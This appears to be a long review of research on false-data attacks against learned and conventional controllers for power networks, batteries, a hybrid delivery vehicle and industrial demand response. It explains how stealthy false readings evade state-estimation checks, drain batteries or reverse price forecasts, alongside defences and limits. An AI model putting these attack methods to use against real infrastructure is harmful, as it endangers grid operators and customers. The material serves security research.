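Dai and colleagues' Multi-Agent Directed Shift Attack has two versions. One searches for the false data that change a single agent's decision the most, and the other pushes all the agents' actions in the same direction. Both versions made the network perform worse, and even small perturbations significantly increased losses and caused overvoltage. The attack did more damage than random noise or the fast gradient sign method.

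Errors in a common direction have a larger effect because their power adds up on the line. Suppose ten batteries each make an error of 0.5 MW. If the directions are random, most of the errors cancel and the typical total is about 1.6 MW (0.5 MW times the square root of ten). If all ten err in the same direction, the total is 5 MW. On the 20 kV line described above, the random errors would change the voltage by 1.6%, and the errors in a common direction would change it by 5%, which is half the width of the permitted range.

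Dai and colleagues also found that an attack limited to a single time step could degrade the network. In CityLearn, an agent could offset a small charging error in later hours, but if the voltage at the far end of a line exceeds its limit at noon, better decisions at 1 p.m. don't undo the violation.

Training reduces these effects but doesn't remove them. In Su's results, adversarial training recovered only part of the lost performance. In the 2026 paper, Dai and colleagues use a training penalty they call gradient levelling and report that it effectively mitigates the attacks. Chung and Zhang trained their voltage-control agent on iterated gradient attacks and report that it kept voltages stable under attack. Both teams tested their defences against the kinds of attack they were designed to resist.

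### False readings that agree with one another

The attacks described so far can change each reading independently, which can make them easy to detect on an electricity network. Suppose an area has 4 MW of load and 3 MW of solar output, so it imports 1 MW. An attacker lowers the load readings by 5% and raises the solar readings by 5%, giving 3.8 MW and 3.15 MW. These readings imply imports of 0.65 MW, but the substation meter still shows 1 MW.

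In *Physics-Constrained Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based SCOPF*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2023) looked for false data that would pass such a comparison. Optimal power flow is economic dispatch with the network equations included. Security-constrained optimal power flow (SCOPF) also requires the network to stay within its limits if a component fails, usually any single line or generator. An agent for this task therefore has to leave spare capacity on lines that look underused.

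State estimation, the usual check, finds the voltages x̂ that best explain the measurements z and tests the mismatch z − h(x̂), where h(x̂) stands for the readings that those voltages would produce. To stay hidden, an attacker can choose a change c in the voltages and alter the measurements by exactly the amount that would go with it:

a = h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂)

The software then finds x̂ + c in place of x̂, and the mismatch is

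(z + a) − h(x̂ + c) = z − h(x̂)

The quantity being checked is the same as before the attack, so a check that raised no alarm on the true data raises none on the false data. According to Zeng, the lead author, false observations stay hidden only if they follow the physical constraints of the power system.

That condition makes the search harder, since most combinations of small changes violate the nonlinear equations. For their targeted attack, Zeng and colleagues first design what they call a constructor function, then transform the task into an optimisation without constraints. In such a transformation, the attacker generally varies a few free quantities, such as voltages, and calculates all the other readings from them, so that every candidate satisfies the equations.

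To keep the false readings consistent, the attacker also has to change more of them. Adding 50 kW to the load reading at the end of a line with ten metered sections requires raising the flow readings on all ten and adjusting the voltages along the line. If the attacker can't change the substation meter's reading, the total is fixed, and the attacker can only make load appear to move from one node to another. This could still mislead an agent, because 1 MW of load at the far end of a line lowers the voltage more than 1 MW next to the substation.

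Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on winning agents from three contests in the series Learning to Run a Power Network. These agents operate simulated transmission grids, which carry electricity over long distances at high voltage, so the results don't transfer directly to a local distribution network. The 2019 contest used a small test grid with 14 substations, and the two in 2020 used larger ones. The false data evaded the mismatch check and severely affected the grids' operation.

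In these contests, the simulators disconnect a line that stays overloaded for several time steps. Its power then moves to the remaining lines, which may overload as well, and the run ends early if the grid can no longer supply its load. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* tested the winners of the two 2020 contests against an adversary that could disconnect a line every 50 steps, or about every four hours. An attacker would have to operate a real grid's switches to do the same. The attack by Zeng and colleagues requires only false data, which leads the agent to take the harmful actions itself.

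Local networks have fewer sensors than transmission grids, so an attacker has fewer readings to keep consistent and the operator has fewer spare measurements for detecting false ones. Where nobody measures the flow on individual sections, the 50 kW in the example might require changes to only two or three values.

### An agent that signals its own uncertainty

Another way to detect false data is to check whether the agent has seen similar data before. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) simulates two networks in full power-flow detail. One is the 20 kV Oberrhein network, with ten 2 MWh batteries, 102 diesel generators and two substations. The other is a European low-voltage network with 907 nodes. The agent controls generators, batteries, capacitor banks and the tap changers that raise or lower the voltage at a transformer in steps.

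Even on true data, the agent in the larger network left small voltage and loading violations, while a predictive controller used as a reference left none. The agent's operating cost was also about 6% higher than the reference's at the only penalty setting where the costs can be compared. Raising the penalty on voltage violations from 0.75 to 2 times the penalty on overloads cut the voltage violations by two thirds but nearly tripled the overloads. An attack study that counts violations should subtract those that occur without an attack.

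Zhang's attacks falsify voltages, device readings, line loadings and the exchange with the main grid, but not forecasts. They use steps of 0.025 and a total budget of 0.1, twice Su's. The white-box attacker uses the agent's critic, a network that estimates how well the rest of the day will go. It searches for readings that lower the critic's estimate of the return, raise its estimate of the cost of constraint violations, or both.

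The cost estimate weights overloads much more heavily than voltage violations. The model adds up voltage violations in per-unit terms and overloads in percentage points, and by default multiplies both by 1,000. A single node at 1.118 per unit, 0.068 above the limit, therefore adds 68 to the estimate, while a line loaded to 101% adds 1,000. An attacker who maximises this estimate would mostly look for overloads, and would ignore a local overvoltage like Su's unless it spread to many nodes.

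Another problem with targeting the critic is that the critic estimates the return from the falsified data, not from the true situation. A false reading of high grid imports lowers the estimate because days with high imports are expensive, even if the agent's order stays the same. Some of the attacker's effort may therefore go into lowering the estimate without making the order more harmful. The black-box attack has the same weakness. It also assumes that the attacker can see the agent's estimate of its own return, which a controller in service would not need to output.

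Zhang measures the effect of these attacks by the agent's uncertainty rather than by voltages or overloads. The agent for the Oberrhein network has five critics, each of which makes four slightly different predictions of the return, for 20 in all. The predictions agree when the situation resembles the training data and spread out when it is unfamiliar. In a simplified example with three predictions of the day's return, values of −16, −17 and −18 have a variance of 0.67, while −10, −17 and −24 have a variance of about 33. This disagreement is called epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty from lack of knowledge. The agent separately calculates how much the return would vary because of weather, load and prices, a variation that training cannot remove.

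The disagreement generally grew with each step of the white-box attack, but only at some hours under the black-box attack. In the larger network, Zhang tested the signal on a mixture of unusual conditions. With the largest group of critics, a threshold that caught 95% of the unusual cases also flagged 5.8% of the normal ones, or about 21 false alarms a year if each case is a day. A much simpler statistical method did almost as well, flagging 5.9% of the normal cases.

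The critics' disagreement was more useful for telling harmful cases from harmless ones. Its rank correlation was 0.61 with the loss of reward and 0.46 with the increase in constraint cost. For the simpler methods, the correlations were slightly negative with the loss of reward and close to zero with the increase in constraint cost. An operator who can investigate only a few alarms would therefore learn more from the critics' disagreement than from the simpler methods.

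When the disagreement exceeds a threshold, Zhang's system hands control from the agent to a conventional optimiser, which computes the cheapest orders for the next step that stay within the limits. At one setting, the optimiser removed 94% of the excess constraint cost in critical cases, but it took over in 75.8% of the test episodes. At a less cautious setting, it removed 88% and took over in 61.5%. In unusual conditions, the optimiser would be in control most of the time.

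Zhang set the threshold using load surges, price spikes and similar events, in which the readings are unusual but accurate. False readings are a harder case, because an optimiser that shares the agent's data will satisfy the network's limits only as calculated from those readings. The alarm is still valuable if someone uses it to check the sensors. An attacker who knew about the alarm could also look for false data on which the critics agree, but Zhang doesn't test this.

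### Attacks on faster control

Dispatch agents leave the second-by-second control of voltage and frequency to other systems. Some researchers have given that task to learned agents, where false data can do harm much faster. *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control* (2025) simulates an agent that handles secondary control in a microgrid that runs on its own. Subtle attacks that depended on the state of the system made control significantly worse without alerting conventional monitoring. Large false readings left the controller unable to observe the system at all, but operators could notice them more easily.

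Coordinated attacks on several channels at once caused the most severe result, temporary instability in frequency and voltage. The study's attacks targeted the agent's commands as well as its readings. An attacker who can alter commands doesn't need to deceive the agent, so the instability is weak evidence of what false readings alone could do.

Other work on this layer divides the task among several agents. *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control* (Shereen, Kazari and Dán) studies such agents in islanded microgrids supplied through inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the network. *Vulnerability Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Distributed Secondary Voltage Control in Microgrids* (Taher and Sarwat, 2026) examines two attack scenarios on a 14-node microgrid with six inverter-connected sources, whose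 agents depend on shared measurements and communication. Zeng also worked on attacks against learned emergency control that aim to prevent the grid from recovering. The accompanying defence compares successive observations and corrects them, relying on real conditions rarely changing abruptly.

None of this by itself makes a dispatch agent more dangerous. An agent that acts every 15 minutes can't produce the rapid swings that destabilise frequency, but it can leave the faster controllers with too little reserve to handle a disturbance.

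### How dangerous the violations would be

A voltage of 1.118 would mean 257 V on a 230-volt supply, if the local transformer passed the rise on in proportion. A simple electric heater would draw 25% more power, because its power grows with the square of the voltage. The European supply standard, EN 50160, allows deviations of 10% from the nominal voltage in normal operation, so Su's lowest voltage, 0.936, would comply but the highest would not. The ITIC curve, an American industry guideline for computer equipment, allows 110% of nominal voltage indefinitely and 120% for half a second, so long periods at 1.118 could damage some electronics.

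The 1.06 in the line example, by contrast, breaks the limit that dispatch studies use, which is stricter than the European standard, but customers would probably notice nothing. Counts of violations, such as Chung and Zhang's, may include both kinds, which could be told apart only by the size of each violation.

Duration is harder to judge, because the simulation's time step sets a minimum. In Zhang's model, an order lasts an hour, so a violation lasts at least that long. Some violations end when the batteries run out, and each of the ten batteries in the Oberrhein network can discharge at full power for at most four hours. Diesel generators can keep running as long as they have fuel. Long steps matter most for overloads, since a line or transformer takes time to heat up. At 107% of the permitted current, a line produces about 15% more heat than at its limit, which is harmless for a minute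 but could shorten the line's life if it happened every afternoon.

Inverters would cut short most severe overvoltages. Under the American standard IEEE 1547-2018, the default settings make an inverter disconnect if the voltage stays above 1.10 for 2 seconds, or 13 seconds for one category of device. The voltage of 1.118 in Su's test is high enough to trigger this. Zhang's model has no such disconnection, so its solar panels keep feeding in power at any voltage. Disconnection would bring the voltage down within seconds wherever solar panels or batteries had caused the rise, but it would also cut off their power. If 3 MW of solar panels disconnected for an hour, their owners would lose 3 MWh, worth €300 at €100 per MWh, or about five times the cost of the extra losses in Su's test. By default, the inverters wait five minutes before reconnecting, and a persistent attack could then force them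 off again. In an islanded microgrid, the sudden loss of 3 MW could leave customers without power.

Tap changers can reduce or worsen the effect of an attack, depending on what controls them. In many networks, an automatic regulator adjusts the taps according to its own voltage measurement at the substation. It would correct an error that affected the whole network, but in the line example it would measure 1.02 at the substation and might do nothing about 1.06 at the far end. Zhang's agent controls the taps itself. Each Oberrhein transformer has nine steps of 1.5% in either direction, so misleading the agent could in principle shift the voltage by up to 13.5% for every customer the transformer serves. Giving the agent this control removes the independent protection of an automatic regulator, so a simulation of this design will find larger violations than would occur in a network that has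 one.

Human operators and their software are another safeguard that few attack simulations model. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerability Assessment of N-1 Reliable Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks*, find the worst false data for a conventional transmission grid by solving a two-level optimisation problem. The attacker chooses data to maximise the real flow on a target line, knowing that the operator will respond with the cheapest dispatch for the data received. They argue that the consequences of an attack can't be understood without modelling the routines that control rooms use, including real-time contingency analysis, which repeatedly calculates what would happen if a component failed, and a dispatch constrained by the results.

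How much these routines would help against a misled agent depends on where the attacker alters the data. If the attacker alters it between the control room's database and the agent, the operators still have the true readings and can see the overload or overvoltage on their screens. If the attacker alters it at the sensors, the contingency analysis uses the same false readings as the agent, and the first sign of trouble may be a customer's complaint or a line that disconnects.

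## Experiments with falsified battery measurements

False charge readings had almost no effect on voltages in Su's simulation, but they matter more when a battery has to last until morning. Researchers have tested the effects of false readings in a grid-connected microgrid, an islanded microgrid and a delivery vehicle with a backup engine. In simulation, false data kept a full battery idle and drained others far below their operating limits, though none of these experiments measured damage to a cell.

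### How software estimates the state of charge

The agent receives prices ready to use, but software has to estimate a battery's state of charge from voltage and current. The dissertation *Cyber Security of Grid-Scale Battery Energy Storage Systems* explains that no sensor can measure state of charge directly.

One method estimates a battery's state of charge from its voltage at rest, which rises as the battery fills. According to the review *The Methods for Estimating State of Charge in Lithium-Ion Batteries*, the battery must first stand unused for a long time. The relationship between voltage and charge also changes as the battery ages, so engineers have to remeasure it periodically.

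Another method adds up the current that flows in and out, counting charging current as positive:

new charge = old charge + current × time / capacity

This works while the battery is running, but the result depends on the starting value, and measurement errors accumulate, as *Estimation of battery SOC using a combined approach of temporal convolutional networks* notes. If the sensor on a 1,000 ampere-hour battery reads 5 amperes too high, the error in the estimate grows by half a percentage point every hour, or 12 points in a day.

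A Kalman filter combines the two methods. It predicts the voltage that should go with the counted charge, then corrects the estimate if the measured voltage is different:

corrected charge = counted charge + K × (measured voltage − predicted voltage)

K sets how strongly the filter reacts to the difference. The correction is weak for lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries, which are common in grid storage, because their voltage hardly changes over much of the charge range. *Residual Bias Compensation Filter for Physics-Based SOC Estimation* (2025) identifies this flat voltage curve as the reason their charge is hard to observe.

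Even without an attack, state-of-charge errors can reach 30% in working LFP systems, according to Stanford Sustainability Accelerator's *Fast and accurate state-of-charge estimation for lithium iron phosphate batteries*. An anonymous developer quoted in Energy-Storage.news' *Do LFP battery systems deliver lower returns than NMC ones?* complained that LFP systems lose market revenue because operators take them out of service every day to recalibrate.

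A false current reading also has a longer effect than a false price. Once the true price returns, the agent's next decision uses correct data, although the earlier mistake may have left the battery with too much or too little energy. The error accumulated from false current readings stays in the estimate even after the true readings return. In the example, the 12-point error would remain until the voltage correction removed it or the battery rested long enough for a fresh estimate.

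In some experiments, the attacker falsifies only the measurements the scheduler receives. In others, the false measurements also reach the battery management system and can cause its protection functions to respond incorrectly.

### A full battery that read as nearly empty

Penetration testing means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Penetration Testing of a Microgrid Control Algorithm*, Neal, Dagdougui and colleagues (2020) trained a learning agent to attack the controller of a simulated microgrid with solar panels, a battery and three households. The controller was a conventional optimiser that planned 24 hours ahead using perfect forecasts.

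Every hour, the controller switched the battery on or off. When the battery was on, it absorbed the whole solar surplus or covered the whole deficit. When it was off, the microgrid traded with the main grid, buying at 6.5 to 13.4 cents per kWh and selling at 5 cents. The controller kept the charge between 75% and 100% and reserved the rest for emergencies.

The attacker could change only the charge value that the controller received. It trained on 1,000 repetitions of the same 48 hours, with the microgrid's cost as its reward, and learned to report a charge close to 75%. The controller then acted as if the battery had almost no energy to spare and bought electricity in the evening instead of using the battery to reduce the peak. Surplus solar energy kept the battery full or filled it further.

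In one run that started at 80% charge, the two-day cost rose from $2.74 to $4.55. The table gives averages over ten runs for each starting charge. It also covers a weaker attack that could shift the reading by at most 5%.

| Starting charge | Cost with true data | Cost with reading shifted by up to 5% | Cost with any reading from 75% to 100% | Average true charge with any reading allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
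| 75% | $3.62 | $3.95 | $4.13 | 80.5% |
| 80% | $2.74 | $3.41 | $3.83 | 83.1% |
| 85% | $2.48 | $2.97 | $4.41 | 89.8% |
| 90% | $1.87 | $2.47 | $4.60 | 95.5% |
| 95% | $1.58 | $1.74 | $4.65 | 100.0% |
| 100% | $1.06 | $1.45 | $4.75 | 100.0% |

The largest cost increase, 348%, was $3.69 over two days. With true data, starting with the battery at 100% charge instead of 75% saved $2.56, roughly the value of the extra stored energy. The attacked battery was still full at the end, so up to $2.56 of the $3.69 reflects unused stored energy rather than a permanent loss. The remaining $1.13 or more came from mistakes such as failing to store midday solar energy for the evening.

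The battery that started at 95% charge reportedly averaged 100.0% over the two days, which would require it to fill within about six minutes. The exact charge figures may therefore be unreliable, but the pattern across the six starting levels is clear.

Neal and colleagues conclude that understating the charge harms this controller most. That result follows partly from scoring the attack by cost. Overstating the charge could make the controller use up the emergency reserve and leave the households without backup, but it would also lower the two-day bill, so training an attacker to raise the bill would not favor it. The attacker was also trained and tested on the same two days, so its success on other days is unknown.

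### An island that ran out of energy before morning

Overstating a battery's charge is more dangerous when no main grid can supply the missing energy. In *Invisible Manipulation*, Xiao, Song and colleagues (2025) simulated an islanded microgrid with a 4.5 MW solar farm and a 3 MW, 12 MWh battery. The energy manager tries to keep the charge between 20% and 90%. Near 20%, it disconnects less important loads. If the charge falls lower and there is too little sunlight to recharge the battery, the battery and the microgrid shut down.

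As in the penetration test, the attacker was a learning agent. It falsified the voltage, current and charge values that the battery sent to a control centre, while the local battery management system kept the true readings. The agent trained on 18 days of recorded operation, and the researchers tested it on two more days in a real-time simulator, with the control centre running on a separate computer.

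The control centre checked the data in three ways. It rejected values outside the normal range, compared the battery data with measurements from the rest of the network, and checked the reported charge against its own estimate. But that estimate used voltage and current values sent over the same compromised link, so a match did not show that the reported charge was correct.

None of the 16 attacks triggered the network comparison, and the final charge errors ranged from 8.1 to 26.2 percentage points. The energy manager kept the false reading within its limits, so the true charge had to fall below them. In one test, the true charge was 3.2% at 8 a.m., while the control centre's reading was about 21%. The 17.9-point difference amounts to 2.1 MWh, enough to supply a 500 kW load for about four hours. In three other tests, the true charge fell to around zero before the attack ended.

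The attacks needed time to build up an error. In those designed to maximize the error, the final error was 8.1 points after nine hours and 17.9 points after 30 hours. The checks thus slowed the attacks even without raising an alarm. Two attacks with a target of 30 points reached only 19.4 and 26.2.

A better-trained attacker might do more harm than those results show. Over the same 24 hours, the attack designed to maximise the error reached 15.5 points, while the one with a target of 30 reached 26.2, so the first attack had evidently not found the worst case.

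A defender might do better by examining many readings together. The comparison with the network produces a mismatch score every minute, and the alarm goes off only if a single score is too high. The median score was 16% to 31% higher in the attacked runs than in the run without an attack. A test of a whole day's scores might detect that difference, but it would have to tell an attack from normal variation between days, which Xiao and colleagues did not examine.

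They also assumed an attacker with detailed knowledge of the network and the charge estimator. The result shows that a false charge value can pass these checks, but not that an outsider could easily produce one. An earlier attack by Zhuang and Liang, described in the survey *False Data Injection Threats in Active Distribution Systems* (2021), shifted a charge estimate by 17% and also passed similar checks, but according to Xiao and colleagues, it had to change other network measurements as well as the battery's.

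Xiao and colleagues measured the false and true charge but inferred the blackout from the energy manager's rules. If the attack ended at 8 a.m., the control centre would suddenly receive the true value of 3.2% and shut the system down. The researchers suggest that operators might blame natural battery ageing. An ordinary estimation error seems more believable, because capacity doesn't fade by 18 points overnight, whereas charge estimates in LFP systems can be wrong by more than that.

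### False measurements inside the battery management system

The management system in Xiao and colleagues' microgrid could still have disconnected the battery when it was empty. Trevizan, O'Brien and Rao (2024), in *Detecting Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks in State of Charge Estimation*, studied attacks in which the false data reach the management system's own estimator. They simulated three battery cells in series for two and a quarter hours, with an attacker who could change every voltage and current reading.

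Once the attack began, the estimated charge drifted away from the true charge. The anomaly detector flagged 0.0014% of the readings, below its expected false alarm rate of 0.01%, so the attacked data looked normal. The attacker needed accurate models of the cells and access to all their measurements, which is much more than an attacker would need to change one number on its way to a scheduler.

The proposed defence adds a secret, changing offset to each sensor reading, and the management system subtracts it again. An attacker who doesn't know the offsets loses track of the true charge and can no longer keep the false readings consistent. With this defence, the detector flagged 2.48% of the readings, about 250 times the expected rate. Detection takes time, however, because the attacker's estimate of the charge must first become inaccurate enough. The detector also doesn't distinguish an attack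 from a faulty sensor.

Trevizan and colleagues conjecture that such an attack could damage cells by bypassing the protection, or make a healthy battery unavailable by triggering it unnecessarily. They did not test either outcome in their simulation.

### A learned energy manager in a delivery vehicle

*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes the closest experiment to an attack on a dispatch agent's charge reading. It studied an electric delivery vehicle with a small engine that can recharge its battery on long trips. The agent decides how much to use the engine, a choice similar to running a generator in a microgrid.

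The agent does not switch the engine on directly. It adjusts L, the expected length of the trip, and the vehicle starts the engine when the battery's charge falls below

100% × (1 − 0.9 × distance travelled / L)

up to a maximum of 60%. After 30 miles with L set to 50, for example, the threshold is 46%. Raising L to 60 moves the threshold to 55%, so a battery at 50% would start the engine. Lowering L to 40 moves it to 32.5%, and a battery at 40% would then get no help from the engine.

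Wang and colleagues attacked an agent that read seven inputs, including time, distance, position, fuel use and state of charge. They ran the attacks in simulations of 52 recorded delivery trips of 38 to 57 miles. On a 40-mile trip that needed no fuel, false data made the vehicle burn 2.65 litres. On a 50-mile trip, the agent reduced the expected distance when it should have increased it, and the battery's charge fell below its 10% minimum.

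The attack on the longer trip changed each input by no more than 2% of its range. The attack on the shorter trip had a nominal limit of 5%, but it could concentrate the change on fewer inputs and shift a single input by up to 13%. Random errors of the same nominal size did much less harm on average. An attacker who could only query the agent did almost as well as one who had its network weights, because the agent has only seven inputs and the attacker could test them one by one.

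The vehicle had the correct charge reading throughout, since the attacker altered only the data sent to the agent over the internet. The battery still discharged deeply because the vehicle compared that reading with a threshold the agent had set using the false data. Independent protection therefore needs its own limit as well as its own measurement. A rule that always started the engine at, say, 15% charge would have reduced the shortfall, depending on how fast the engine could recharge the battery.

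The average scores don't show whether the attacks more often wasted fuel or left the battery low, because the reward combines the two. A minute below 10% charge counts as much as an hour of running the engine, so a poor score could come from a lot of wasted fuel or a few minutes of low charge. The attacks also altered all seven inputs, so the study can't isolate the effect of a false charge reading.

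### False estimates of battery health

A battery's state of health is its present capacity as a share of its original capacity. It matters to dispatch because software divides by the present capacity to calculate the percentage of charge left. Suppose an old battery can store 80 kWh, but false data lead the software to assume 95 kWh. After the full battery has delivered 76 kWh, the software calculates that 20% is left, while the true figure is 5%. The error would recur on every cycle until someone remeasured the capacity.

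Two studies from 2026 show that attackers can mislead neural networks that estimate battery health. Min, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *Generating imperceptible adversarial examples via low-frequency aware transfer attacks*, tested seven kinds of network that sort batteries into three stages of ageing from their voltage records. The networks made almost no mistakes on true data, scoring about 1.0 out of 1, but their average score fell to 0.54 under an attack that needed no access to the network.

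The attack changed the slow trends in the voltage record but kept its overall shape, which made the false records hard to recognise. Most of the detectors the researchers trained to tell true records from false ones were right about 60% of the time or less, compared with 50% for guessing.

In the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning Reveals Stealthy Risks in Battery Health Estimation* (2026), a trained attack model falsifies voltage and current readings together, adjusting the changes as the battery ages. In tests on two battery datasets, it could steer estimates of battery health while keeping the false readings physically plausible.

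Mistaking a healthy battery for a worn one leads to needless maintenance, and the opposite mistake can leave a degraded cell in service. Neither study connected the false estimates to a dispatch agent or a running battery, so the effect on charging decisions has only been inferred.

### Idle capacity and battery wear

The penetration test measured idle capacity directly, and evidence from ordinary errors in charge estimates suggests that the effect would be similar in practice. The storage company Powin and the firm Tierra Climate found in a white paper that each 1% of error in the charge estimate reduces usable capacity by 1.2%, according to ESS News' *Why battery operators can't afford to misjudge charge levels* (2025). If that ratio holds for larger errors, a 10% error would take 1.44 MWh out of use in a 12 MWh battery. They also warn of penalties for operators who overestimate their charge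 and then fail to deliver what they have sold.

None of these battery experiments measured wear. Cao and colleagues distinguish cyclic ageing, which depends on how deeply and how fast the battery charges and discharges, from calendar ageing, which continues even when the battery is idle and depends on temperature and state of charge. Lithium-ion cells generally age faster when left fully charged, so the attack on the microgrid would probably have replaced cyclic ageing with faster calendar ageing.

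A dispatch agent's reward can omit the aging of a battery that stands full and idle. The design by Cao and colleagues, for example, counts wear only per kilowatt-hour moved, so an idle hour adds no wear cost. An attack that keeps the battery full could therefore lower the wear cost in the reward while the battery continued to age.

The best evidence that attacks cause needless cycling still comes from the targeted attack in CityLearn, but the researchers didn't measure battery wear there either. The cost of wear also depends on cycle depth. Eight swings of 10 percentage points move as much energy as one swing of 80, but they usually age the cells less. A fixed charge per kilowatt-hour is the same for both, so it can overstate the cost of an attack that causes many small cycles.

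### Deep discharge, overcharge and fire

Deep discharge has been measured only in simulation. The limits that the batteries crossed, 20% charge in Xiao and colleagues' microgrid and 10% in the delivery vehicle, were operating limits that keep energy in reserve. Battery makers usually define 0% as the lowest charge for normal use, so a cell at 3.2% is nearly empty but not necessarily damaged. Damage becomes more likely if the battery discharges below 0%, which a working management system prevents by disconnecting it. In an islanded microgrid, disconnecting the battery protects the cells but causes a blackout.

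None of these experiments produced an overcharge. The false readings in the penetration test could have led the controller to charge a full battery, but the simulated battery's average charge never exceeded 100%. Xiao and colleagues tested only readings that were too high, which cause the battery to drain, although readings that were too low could make the energy manager charge it past 90%. They list fire and explosion among the possible hazards of a wrong charge estimate but report no cell temperatures or damage.

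A serious overcharge could cause thermal runaway, in which a cell heats itself faster than it can lose the heat and may catch fire. For a false charge reading at the scheduler to lead to this, the management system would also have to let charging continue after the cells reached their maximum voltage. That limit does not depend on the charge estimate, so the management system can stop charging in time even if its estimate is badly wrong. In LFP cells, the voltage is nearly flat in the middle of the charge range but rises steeply close to full, which makes the cut-off more dependable than the estimate.

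An attacker who falsified the cell voltages inside the management system could defeat both the estimate and this cut-off. The battery would then overheat unchecked only if the charging equipment's voltage limit also failed or was set too high, and the temperature sensors and disconnecting switches failed to stop the overheating. Some of these safeguards may share a sensor or a controller, so one false measurement could disable more than one. The number of independent safeguards depends on the installation and can't be determined from a simulation that contains only an energy manager and a battery model.

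## The same false data given to schedulers that are not learned

The scheduler that left a full battery idle in the penetration test was a conventional optimiser, misled by a false charge reading. Part of the harm in attack studies therefore comes from the false data and would occur with any scheduler. To measure how much harm learning adds, researchers would have to give the same false observations to a learned agent and an optimiser running the same battery. The experiments in CityLearn, in multi-energy systems and on distribution networks didn't make that comparison, so the evidence has to come from separate tests of conventional schedulers.

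### A factory scheduled on a false price forecast

Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, studied factories that shift production towards hours when electricity is cheap. A neural network forecasts the next day's 24 hourly prices on the German market, and an optimiser computes the cheapest production schedule for those prices. The network's inputs are the previous day's prices and forecasts of demand, wind and solar output. The attacker knows the network's weights and can alter its inputs, but can't change the schedule or the factory's own data.

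The main test plant normally runs at 1 MW. It can drop to half that power or exceed it by 5% to 50%, depending on the version, and a tank holds up to three hours of product. The plant must make the same total amount every day, whatever the prices.

The researchers compared two attacks. An untargeted attack pushes the price forecast as far as possible from its original values. A "mirror" attack tries to turn the day's price profile upside down by pulling each hour towards

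target price = average − 3 × (forecast price − average)

If the average price is €100 per MWh, the target is €220 for an hour forecast at €60 and −€20 for an hour forecast at €140. The perturbation budget determines how close the forecast gets to these targets.

Kortmann and Cramer state the budget in standard deviations of each input. After inspecting plots of the altered data, they judged 0.1 to be the largest change a person might overlook. Under the mirror attack with that budget, flexible operation kept about 90% of its financial advantage over running at constant power. Eliminating the most flexible plant's advantage took a budget of 0.5, which produced obvious jumps in the wind forecast.

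For an input spread evenly over its range, 0.1 standard deviations is about 0.03 of the range, the same perturbation limit that cancelled most of the savings from CityLearn's continuous-action agents. This suggests that an optimiser is less sensitive to false data than an agent, even when a neural network supplies its prices. The comparison is rough because the equipment, attacked inputs and attack goals all differed.

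The limit of 0.1 is also a judgement by eye, and the researchers did not test automatic detection. A company could make such an attack harder by comparing its inputs with the German demand, wind and solar forecasts that European grid operators publish.

### Why the larger forecast error did less harm

The untargeted attack caused forecast errors two to three times as large as the mirror attack did, but it cost the plant much less. Even at a budget of 0.5, the plant kept more than 70% of its savings. The untargeted attack often moved the whole price profile up or down, which hardly affects the schedule, as the illustrative battery showed. If every price is wrong by the same amount c, the cost of a schedule that uses power pₜ in hour t becomes

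Σ (priceₜ + c) × pₜ = Σ priceₜ × pₜ + c × Σ pₜ

If a plant has no efficiency losses, its daily production target fixes its total electricity use, so the last term is the same for every schedule and the cheapest schedule stays the cheapest. The mirror attack instead targets the order of the hours by price, and a much smaller error can reverse the order of two hours with similar prices.

Kortmann and Cramer explain the same result geometrically. The plant's limits on power, storage and production define a many-sided set of permitted schedules, and the cheapest schedule lies at one of its corners. A change in prices alters the chosen schedule only if it is large enough, and in the right direction, to make another corner cheaper. The mirror attack changed more of the variables that define the chosen corner than the untargeted attack did.

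A company that monitors only the average error of its price forecasts could therefore miss the more expensive attack. The 90% figure is not a guarantee, because the mirror attack is a rule of thumb that ignores which hours a particular plant can use. Kortmann and Cramer expect that more sophisticated attacks could cause larger losses.

### How flexibility and season change the loss

A more flexible plant saves more money but can also lose more to an attacker. Without an attack, the plant that could exceed its normal power by 5% saved 3.2% of its electricity costs, and the one that could exceed it by 50% saved 8.3%. Small attacks removed roughly the same share of each plant's savings. On a monthly bill of €100,000, losing a tenth of the savings would cost the less flexible plant €320 and the more flexible one €830.

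Above a budget of about 0.35, flexibility became a disadvantage. The most flexible plant had the highest costs because it could follow the false prices more closely, while a less flexible plant had to keep running near its normal power.

The researchers also modelled four industrial processes. Their results for the mirror attack in November 2024 show that a small percentage can amount to a large sum. The shares in the table are calculated from the published euro amounts.

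| Process | Saving without attack | Extra cost at a budget of 0.1 | Extra cost at a budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 (4% of the saving) | €60,400 (75%) |
| Chlorine | €9,000 | €600 (7%) | €8,000 (89%) |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 (6%) | €401,500 (132%) |
| Hydrogen from water | €896,000 | €40,900 (5%) | €785,500 (88%) |

At the smaller budget, the hydrogen plant lost the most money, €40,900, but this was less than 0.6% of its electricity bill. At the larger budget, the aluminium plant would have paid €96,500 less if it had ignored the forecasts and run at constant power.

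Under the mirror attack with a budget of 0.5, the most flexible version of the main test plant still benefited from adjusting its production in summer, but in winter (November) the benefit fell to about zero. Solar output strongly shapes summer prices, and that pattern was difficult for the attack to reverse.

### Why a battery has more to lose

The earlier *Adversarial Attacks on Demand Side Management of a Grid-Scale Battery Storage* (Cramer, 2024) gave a less reassuring result for batteries. It simulated a 1,200 kWh battery that buys and sells on the day-ahead market. The simulated system also used a price forecaster followed by a linear optimiser, but the attacker could see neither. As in the black-box attack on CityLearn, the attacker used a substitute model, here trained on the company's inputs (forecasts of demand minus wind and solar output) and its trading commitments. The attack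 pushed the trades towards their historical average because constant operation earns less than trading on price differences.

Without an attack, the battery charged between midnight and 4 a.m. on 1 July 2019 and discharged between 5 and 7 a.m. Under one of the attacks, it charged between 6 and 7 a.m., when the price peaked.

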